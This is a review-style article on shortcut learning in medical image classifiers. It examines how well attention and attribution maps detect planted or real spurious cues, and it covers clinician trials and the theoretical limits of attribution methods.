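Rechecking a network trained with an attribution penalty requires a different attribution method from the one used in the penalty. Training has pushed the network's gradients or Grad-CAM maps towards the approved region, so a clean map of the same kind mostly shows that training reduced the penalty. Occlusion with a grey or mirrored strip is a more independent check.

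Both the old and the new version need to be trained several times. In the skull-stripping experiment, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about four to five points for most versions of the scans, so comparing one run of each could easily suggest an improvement that isn't there.

The accuracies before and after the correction are easiest to interpret together:

| New patients, training hospitals | Patients at an outside hospital | Likely explanation |
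|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds or rises | The network has lost a shortcut |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The correction removed real evidence or damaged the images |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | The border mattered little, or another cue has replaced it |
| Accuracy rises | Accuracy holds | The correction added a cue that works only in the training data |

Skull-stripping comes closest to the last row, with a gain of 10.5 points in ADNI and 0.6 in Austria. The rows are only a guide, because a shortcut may also work at the outside hospital. A developer who uses the outside results to choose between corrections needs data from another hospital for the final test, because the first is no longer independent.

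A correction can create a new edge that the network may use as a shortcut, so the developer should check there first. Masking creates an edge along the outline of the organ, which may be too far from the edge of the image to count in the original border share. The developer can measure attribution in a narrow band along the outline, then enlarge or shrink every mask slightly and see whether the scores change. After cropping, the developer can train a simple classifier on only the dimensions of each crop to see whether they predict the diagnosis.

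The replacement cue may also have nothing to do with borders. Müller and Berens warn that a network that loses one shortcut can switch to another, since the COVID-19 X-rays contained several. Ross and colleagues describe a way to look for such substitutes without annotations. They train a network, mark the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train another network that is penalised for relying on those pixels, and repeat until accuracy drops or the maps stop changing. In their coloured images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance. An expert can then examine each network's maps and decide which cues are medically reasonable.

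## How often attention maps find a planted shortcut

Nobody knows every shortcut that a real diagnostic network uses, so researchers can't count how many its attention maps miss. Instead, they plant a shortcut by adding a mark, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, and confirm that the trained network relies on it. Then they check whether the maps highlight the mark, or whether people looking at the maps notice a problem.

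Confirming reliance matters because a network may ignore the mark, in which case a map that leaves it blank is correct. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance with a simple intervention test:

spurious score = share of unmarked images that switch to class j when someone adds the mark

The score is the share of images that the network moves to class j, the class that had the mark in training, when the mark is added. It excludes images that the network already assigned to j. If adding a tag moves 180 of 200 images to class j, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a network as relying on the mark if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

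Experiments of this kind have addressed three separate questions:

- Does the map depend on what the network has learned?
- Does it mark a shortcut that the reader already suspects?
- Does it reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

### Maps of networks with random weights

A map that stays the same after a network has lost everything it learned can't help anyone find a shortcut. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps after each step. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Those networks could only guess on new images, so their maps should have differed from those of networks trained on the real labels.

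Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a network.

For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, no longer matched. Someone looking at a display without signs could easily have missed the change. Grad-CAM passed overall, but its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close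 to 0 for unrelated ones.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task had distorted the results. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on tasks like this. The paper does not dispute that a useful map has to depend on the network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

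Results from chest X-rays support these objections. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on networks that detected pneumothorax or pneumonia. A method passed if randomising all the network's weights made its maps less similar to the originals than two different patients' maps usually are to each other. Guided backpropagation passed on both data sets, contrary to the 2018 result, while the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax. Three methods failed on pneumothorax but passed on pneumonia, although the network design was the same.

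A published pass or fail may therefore not apply to another network. Researchers still use the check, for instance on a new network design in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and a developer can run it in minutes. If the border of a scan stays equally bright in the map after all the weights are randomized, the brightness is not evidence of a shortcut. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still miss the shortcut.

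### Marking a shortcut that the reader already suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) edited photographs to place every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly without an animal in them. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that covered the background and left the animal blank. Thirteen methods had an average structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

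In a second comparison, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, but the ideal map came partly from each method's own map of the empty background. A method could therefore score well if its map of the background stayed the same with and without an animal. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 in the first comparison and 0.98 in the second.

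The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues used medical images and also tested for false alarms. The researchers trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, and added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. In another version, they blurred the background instead. The table shows the SSIM between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the planted cue:

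| Cue and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The researchers consider similarity weak at 0.2 to 0.4, moderate at 0.5 to 0.7 and high above 0.75.

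All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it fairly strongly when the network ignored it. Their scores in the two cases differed by only 0.09 to 0.21. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both cases, as expected of a method that responds to outlines. A black bar also has a sharp outline, so a map that highlights it is much more informative when compared with a map from a network known not to use the bar.

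The researchers also explain that developers need to inspect maps for images that contain the suspected cue, computed for the class that the cue indicates. If black bars are linked to disease, for example, the developer needs the map of the disease score for scans with bars, including scans that the network classified as healthy.

#### Planted marks in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared a wider range of methods on networks that detected enlarged hearts. They planted three kinds of mark, based on faults in real X-rays: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. They marked 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased training images and none of the healthy ones. The test images had marks in the same proportions, so the AUC rose as the shortcut became more common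 and was almost 1 when every diseased image had a mark.

They measured how much of the mark each map highlighted:

sensitivity = marked pixels among the map's top 10% / all marked pixels

They included only images whose diagnosis changed when they added or removed the mark, so they knew the mark had been decisive. They also compared each image's maps with and without the mark, since the maps should differ if the diagnosis does.

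Sun and colleagues applied five methods to a trained ResNet-50. SHAP did best overall and was especially good at finding the tag. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The researchers therefore recommend SHAP for checking a trained network, though they used every method with its default settings and did not test occlusion.

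Their sensitivity measure would need adjusting for black bars. The two bars in the earlier padding example fill a quarter of the image, so the top 10% of pixels can cover at most 40% of the bars' area. Even a perfect map would score only 0.4, while a random one would average 0.1.

Sun and colleagues got the most balanced results from Attri-Net, a network that first produces a map for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on those maps. It can't explain an existing network, so a developer would have to train it as a replacement. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a later experiment in which the researchers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays of enlarged hearts. The text was legible in the network's summary of the features it used for that class, so a reader could find it without having to choose the right patient. It also appeared faintly in the summary for edema, although the researchers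 had not added it to that class. They suggest this happened because the two conditions are related.

#### A mark in the corner

The planted cue most like an image border is a white square of 5 × 5 pixels, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds to the top left corner of every automobile in a training set and to none of the cats. The results are detection rates, which are easier to interpret than similarity scores:

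| Test images | Plain gradient finds the corner | Grad-CAM finds the corner |
|---|---|---|
| With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The book calls Grad-CAM the better detector because it usually highlighted the corner even when the square was absent. This is useful for discovering what a network has learned, but it would be misleading as an explanation of one patient's diagnosis, because the map would highlight a cue missing from the scan. A developer repeating the experiment should also count how often the map highlights the corner for a network trained without the square, since feature-map padding can make corners bright too.

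Attention maps can highlight borders that nobody planted just as clearly as planted ones. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) examined two skin cancer networks, each with an AUC of 0.85. Grad-CAM and SHAP maps suggested that one of them relied on the dark corners of the images, which could not have been detected from the AUC. Unlike in the planted experiments, the maps alone could not establish that the network depended on the corners.

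### Cues without a clear outline

In the hand X-rays, the maps marked the blur much less well than the tag, although the networks relied on the blur and it affected only the background. Across the hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35. Even if a map had highlighted the whole background, a reader could not have told from it that the cue was the background's sharpness.

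The shape of a visible cue also affects how well a map shows it. SHAP performed poorly on the bright vertical lines in the chest X-rays, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to the size of its patches. A small tag can fit inside one patch, but a long, thin line crosses many patches that are mostly tissue. The same problem could affect a black margin only a few pixels wide. Only Attri-Net's maps showed the lines in a way that people could readily understand.

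When a cue covers the whole image, as scanner noise does, the map has no single correct place to highlight. The same may be true of cues to a patient's race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites evidence that networks can predict race from medical images in which experts can't see any sign of it.

The results for tags and corner squares are therefore a reasonable guide to how often attention maps find black bars, dark corners and text near the edge. They are little help in judging how often the maps find differences in sharpness or grain, even when those differences come from the same hospital as the bars.

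### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

A developer who doesn't know about a tag may happen to inspect only images without one. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) computed maps of untagged images for a network that relied on the tag and for a normal one. They measured the similarity of the two maps with SSIM, where a higher score means a reader has less to notice. On the hand X-rays, the average SSIM was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed the unknown tag.

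The three lower figures don't clearly support that conclusion, because they count as only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The maps differed, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to the tag. When Arun and colleagues trained the same network design twice to detect pneumothorax, the average SSIM between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. Comparing two normal networks would have shown how much of the difference between the hand X-ray maps came from the tag.

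#### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also found the similarity scores hard to interpret. In their test, maps of pure noise scored at least 0.965 on all three of the 2022 measures, close to the scores of ideal maps. They proposed training a classifier to predict from a single map whether the network relied on a planted cue.

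For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the integrated gradients maps of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on maps from the other 30. Guessing would give 50%:

| Planted cue | Accuracy, dSprites pictures | Accuracy, 3dshapes pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Square in the top left corner | 80% | 100% |
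| Vertical stripe near the left edge | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 98.7% |

On the 3dshapes pictures, accuracy was at least 98% even for images that had no cue and belonged to a class unconnected with it. The researchers could see nothing in those maps that revealed the shortcut. Maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut, even a diffuse one, that people can't see.

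This result is less useful in practice than the accuracy suggests. The classifier learned from 140 networks, each labelled by whether it used that cue. A developer with one diagnostic network and an unknown shortcut has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues present the result as a reason to look for better ways to extract the information, not as a finished detector.

#### What people noticed

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and attention maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. For the network that relied on the background, the median rating was 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. The corresponding medians for a normal network were 4, 4 and 3.

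Most participants said the background-dependent network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. They rejected a network trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. That clue is missing when a shortcut works, because the network mostly predicts correctly on images from the same source.

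The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group that the network might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. For a network that did rely on one, the median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
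| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The concept scores came from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images, such as a hospital tag. Only the participants who received both a warning and concept scores rejected the network. The SmoothGrad maps lowered the median from 4 to 3, so they seem to have made people more cautious without convincing them the network was faulty.

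Both studies used dog breeds, and many participants had little experience with machine learning. The results give reason not to rely on a casual look at a few maps, but they do not show how well a radiologist or an experienced developer would do in a systematic search.

#### Automating the search

*RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to find shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reduces that work by dividing each image into meaningful segments and recording the average attribution in each. In tests with planted shortcuts, the resulting tables revealed cues that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

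This approach works best if the shortcut has its own segment, which automatic segmentation may not provide. In the 2022 study, automatic segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Black bars are easier to isolate because a developer can define their segment directly from the padding, as with the border share.

AI agents can also do some of the reviewing. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), agents examine features extracted from chest X-rays for a study of a pneumothorax classifier. They see where each feature occurs in the images and rate it from 0 (clear evidence of disease) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue). Their instructions list image borders, corners, text and chest drains as examples of spurious cues, so the agents resemble the participants who received a warning. But anything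 outside the pneumothorax itself can count as spurious under the instructions, so the agents can also flag unexpected cues that are visible in the images.

### Agreement with a radiologist's outline

Many medical studies test maps in a different way, by measuring how well they cover the disease. Arun and colleagues compared maps with expert outlines of pneumothorax and with boxes drawn around pneumonia. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the brightest pixels cover the disease and little else:

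| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight attribution methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best of the eight, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average of the experts' markings is the same for every patient and contains no information about the diagnostic network. Yet only XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, agreed with the experts significantly better than this average did. But XRAI failed the test with random weights on both data sets. A map can therefore agree well with the experts without describing the network accurately.

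Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a second group drew outlines to show how closely radiologists agree. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination of method and network. Its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the second group did for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation.

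The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map was inside the device's outline in only 36% of cases. The network might have used something near the device, or the map might have missed a thin tube that the network did use. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the attribution method causes poor localisation.

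If a network relies on a black border, an accurate attention map would highlight the border and score close to zero for overlap with the disease, while a method that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray would score well. Choosing a method by this score could therefore favour one that fails to show the shortcut.

Recent studies still report these scores. *MedicalPatchNet* uses the outlines that Saporta and colleagues collected, and counts how often a map's brightest point falls inside them. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was in the right place for 91% of cases in a set of 912 CT images. That is much better localisation than in the chest X-ray benchmarks, but only an intervention test could establish that the network's predictions depend on the tumours.

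## Why a map on the right organ does not prove the right reason

An attention map that covers a tumour does not prove that the network recognised the tumour. Dahes (2025), in *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules*, trained three networks to sort mammograms into normal, benign and malignant. The best network classified 98.7% of the test images correctly. In the malignant cases it classified correctly, its Grad-CAM maps lay directly on the tumours, which Dahes described as "confirming that the model focused on relevant pathology". A few paragraphs later, Dahes concedes that Grad-CAM shows where a network concentrates but not why it reaches a decision.

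Only 7.6% of the mammograms in this data set were normal, and Dahes raised the share to 33.1% by adding altered copies of only the normal images. All three networks then separated the normal class perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. Normal breasts may be easy to recognise, but the networks could also have detected traces of the alteration. The published maps show malignant cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation is correct.

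Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, draw a similar conclusion about vision transformers. Their pretraining methods moved attention onto lesions, and they describe the resulting maps as "focused on true pathological features". One of their checks scores each image patch by how closely its features resemble the network's summary of the whole image, but a patch can resemble that summary without having much influence on the diagnosis.

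### One number for each place

Suppose a map highlights the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If the attribution method is faithful, the disc influenced the score. But the map doesn't show whether the network used signs of glaucoma there, because it adds together everything the network detected at that spot. Class activation mapping, for example, sums the contributions of all the feature maps at each cell. DenseNet-121 has 1,024 feature maps at its last layer, so each cell of the attention map shows only the total of 1,024 contributions.

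Ophthalmologists look for glaucoma by comparing the cup, a hollow in the centre of the disc, with the disc as a whole. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Two networks could make these contributions to the glaucoma score at the same cell:

| Feature detected at the optic disc | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cup relative to the disc | 3 | 0 |
| Size of the disc | 0 | 3 |
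| Value on the attention map | 3 | 3 |

Network A has learned a clinical sign and network B has not, but their maps are identical. A finer map would locate the evidence more precisely, but would not show which of the two features a network uses. Occlusion and SHAP have the same limitation because they also give each patch a single value.

#### The disc-size experiment

Sourget and colleagues found evidence that this can happen. Besides their chest X-ray experiments, they trained networks on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 retinal photographs from three cameras. When they trained and tested on the same version of the photographs, the AUCs were:

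| What remained visible | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

These figures look reassuring because the networks did best with the disc alone and little better than guessing without it. SHAP highlighted both the disc and the edge of the eye, where text and cropping differed between cameras.

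The researchers then enlarged the cutouts for one class of image and left the other class unchanged. The enlargement changed only how much retina the software left visible. For the networks trained on the disc alone, AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there at all larger ones. Sourget and colleagues conclude that a network whose map highlights the disc may be using the disc's size. They note that clinicians can make a similar mistake by reading small discs as healthy and large discs as glaucoma.

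The experiment does not show that a network trained on whole photographs relies on disc size. The networks that reached 1.0 were trained on cutouts, which make size unusually easy to measure. An enlarged cutout also includes some retina around the disc, which was absent from their training images.

The developer could test this more directly by editing whole photographs in two ways. Enlarging the disc and cup together changes the size of the disc but not the ratio, so network B would respond. Enlarging the cup alone changes the ratio but not the size of the disc, so network A would respond. Both edits affect the same area, so any difference in response comes from the feature that changed and not from its location.

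Disc size varies between populations, so a network that uses it could do worst for patient groups with few photographs in the training data.

### Cues that cover the organ and everything around it

Scanner noise can affect every part of an image, including the organ. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the grain of a referral hospital's scanner. The grain adds 0.1 to each of the 49 cells of the network's attention map, and real signs of disease add another 0.3 to each of the nine cells over the lungs. The lung cells then have a value of 0.4 and the others 0.1.

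After the usual scaling, the lungs appear in full colour and the rest of the image at a quarter of that intensity. The map would look centred on the lungs, even though scanner grain contributes 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 of its total of 7.6, or 64%. If the grain were visible only in tissue and not in the surrounding dark air, the map could follow the anatomy even more closely.

Sourget and colleagues warn that SHAP may miss scanner noise because it explains one image at a time. Comparing images from different scanners is a better way to look for it. For example, a developer can add one scanner's grain to another scanner's images and measure how much the model's scores change. As a control, the developer can repeat the test with grain of equal strength but a different pattern.

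The organ itself can also contain demographic cues, since networks have identified a person's sex from the brain alone. Developers can compare error rates between men and women, or between age groups, within each diagnosis. A difference would reveal a problem that an attention map focused on the brain might not show, though it would not prove that the network uses sex or age.

A network can also use a sound feature and a shortcut together. Sourget and colleagues show SHAP maps for two chest X-rays that a network scored for an enlarged heart. The network used a pacemaker in one and the heart in the other, which had no pacemaker. Pacemakers are linked to the condition but are not evidence of enlargement. If such a shortcut lies close to the organ, a coarse map could show both as one bright patch.

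The opposite error is possible too, because a network can have a good reason to use the border. Suppose the brightness of a lesion depends on both the disease and the exposure of the X-ray, while the brightness of the border depends only on the exposure:

| | Lesion area | Border | Lesion area minus border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patient, exposure 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Healthy patient, exposure 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

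The lesion area alone would rank the healthy patient higher. Subtracting the border corrects the order, even though the border contains no information about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. An accurate map would highlight the border, and cropping it could make the network worse.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In these examples, the map is accurate but answers a different question from the one the reader has in mind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods has a more basic limitation. The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

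- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of several simpler models, its attributions are the sum of theirs.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems also require the possible models to be moderately flexible, which neural networks easily are. Under these conditions, the attributions can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

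A model with one input shows why. Let x be the width of a black bar in arbitrary units, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 2 in the patient's scan. Three networks could give these disease scores:

| Network | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 2 | Score at x = 3 | Attribution at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for all three networks. But if the bar becomes slightly wider, the score rises in the first network, stays the same in the second and falls in the third, so nobody could tell from the attribution which network they had. With many inputs, linearity allows a similar argument for each input.

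The theorems show what can happen, but not how often it happens in trained diagnostic networks. They do not cover Grad-CAM, because its values do not generally add up to a difference in the score. This is not a reason to prefer Grad-CAM, because it has separate faults, such as highlighting regions that cannot affect the output.

A gradient still correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change to an input, wherever the gradient exists. For larger changes, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out how widening the bar from 2 to 3 affects the score, a developer can make that edit and run the model again. The result of this intervention test applies only to the edits and images that the developer tried.

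Correlated features cause a related problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. For two strongly correlated features, the order amounts to a coin toss. If disc size and cup size rise together in the training data, disc size might rank first for one trained network and cup size for another. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over several models. This makes the ranking more stable, but a hospital that uses only one of those networks still needs to know which feature that network relies on.

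### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians could in principle catch a network's mistakes by checking its explanations. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether they do, using deliberately biased models. The Hospitalist reports that they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

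Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the nine came without AI input, to provide a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, and 11.3 points below it with a biased model. Explanations did not prevent this loss of accuracy.

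The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how some of those explanations highlighted irrelevant cues, such as low bone density in patients over 80. If clinicians were misled even when the highlighting was in the wrong place, they would probably have even more trouble noticing a shortcut inside the lungs.

The type of explanation also makes a difference. In another randomised experiment in 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison:

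| AI advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, the researchers found no clear difference, though they had few such cases. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers described this as reliance without verification.

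Radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand, so the experiment tested the explanation format, not an attribution method. Because every participant saw some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than advice alone. Other experiments have compared the two, with mixed results.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8% when the AI's advice came with explanations and 79.1% when it did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of healthy images classified correctly, so that share must have been about 77% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations seem to have helped radiologists dismiss false alarms.

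*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a less favourable result from 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the map's additional 0.8 points could have been due to chance. The neurosurgeons always saw the conditions in the same order, so practice could also have contributed to the gains.

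In interviews reported in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, feature-level explanations helped radiologists verify individual lesions but gave them no way to check the overall logic of the classification. This suggests why maps help with some errors and not others. A radiologist can see from a map that a highlighted spot is not a tumour, but cannot see that the network recognised a real tumour by the grain the scanner left in the image.

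Clinicians' trust is a poor substitute for these measurements. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven medical imaging studies. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted a system slightly more when its stated reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was only 0.087 across 871 images on which the clinicians and the system agreed about the diagnosis. Even a strong correlation would not show that the system used the reasons it gave, because clinicians can find matching reasons persuasive whether or not the system used them.

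### The dispute over clinical use

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer. It recommends thorough testing inside and outside the original hospital, and warns against requiring explanations for clinical use. Jabbour's later trial supports the paper's concern about bias.

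Explanations can help clinicians, as they did in the chest X-ray experiment, but that result measures how people performed with a particular system on particular cases. If clinicians perform better when the system's advice is mostly correct, that does not show they will notice when the system starts relying on a shortcut.

The other reply is that maps are useful to developers and auditors. The Costa Rican researchers proposed using them for debugging, and several groups have since found real shortcuts with them. This is compatible with much of Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, because a developer can follow up a suspicious map by testing the network on edited images and data from new hospitals, while a clinician with one patient usually can't. The case for maps is therefore much stronger before deployment than at the bedside. A hospital should show clinicians a map only if a trial with that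 system, including cases where the system is wrong, has found a benefit.

### Attempts to name the feature

Several research groups now look inside networks for the feature itself. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

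z ≈ b + Σⱼ s(j) · d(j)

Here z is the list of activations at one position in the image, b is a constant, d(j) is the direction that represents feature j, and s(j) is that feature's strength. The dictionary had 12,288 features, but no more than 64 could be active at once. The terms in this sum remain separate, unlike those in an attention map.

The researchers applied the method to RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on X-rays, and kept the 120 features that best separated images with a collapsed lung from the rest. An AI agent rated these features for spuriousness and gave 9 out of 10 to one it described as "bottom image border / black padding strip edge". Other features marked chest drains, electrode leads and text along the top edge.

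They then trained a simple classifier on RAD-DINO's features using 1,152 X-rays. Every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, and nobody else did. To discourage the classifier from using the drain, the researchers added a penalty based on the agent's findings. One version was:

loss = classification loss + λ · (change in score along the unwanted direction)²

This penalty resembles the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it acts on a feature wherever it occurs. The researchers divided the test patients into four groups, by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain, and reported accuracy for the worst group. That accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the 56.0%, although no one had labelled the drains used to find the direction.

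Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The best versions also penalised several directions at once, so the gain doesn't show that the border feature influenced the diagnosis. The agent named each feature by looking at what it highlighted, so the name is itself an inference from location. To find out whether the network relies on the padding, a developer would have to suppress that one feature and measure the scores, then do the same with a feature of similar strength as a control.

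#### A component that looks at the corner

Attention heads in vision transformers control how much information passes between image patches. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of a transformer trained on everyday photographs and found one that often concentrated on text in the top left corner of chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 images from a COVID-19 collection, the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention as the centre.

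When the researchers replaced the corner with artificial tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and barely changed in the others. This is good evidence that the head responded to the corner's content. They found similar heads in two other transformers.

They then switched off the head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays:

| Heads switched off | Diagnoses changed, corner-focused images | Diagnoses changed, other images |
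|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% |

The first group should have changed more if the diagnoses had depended on the text through these heads, but it did not. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other components carry the same information, so removing three heads leaves the shortcut working. They say their results rule out a weak signal.

But the results fit a simpler explanation equally well, in which the head attends to the text but the diagnosis hardly depends on it. The researchers measured how replacing the corner changed the head's attention, but did not report how it changed the diagnosis. The change in diagnosis could distinguish the two explanations, because replacing the corner removes the text for every component at once. Without that result, the head's attention to the text is a reason to test for a shortcut but does not prove that there is one.

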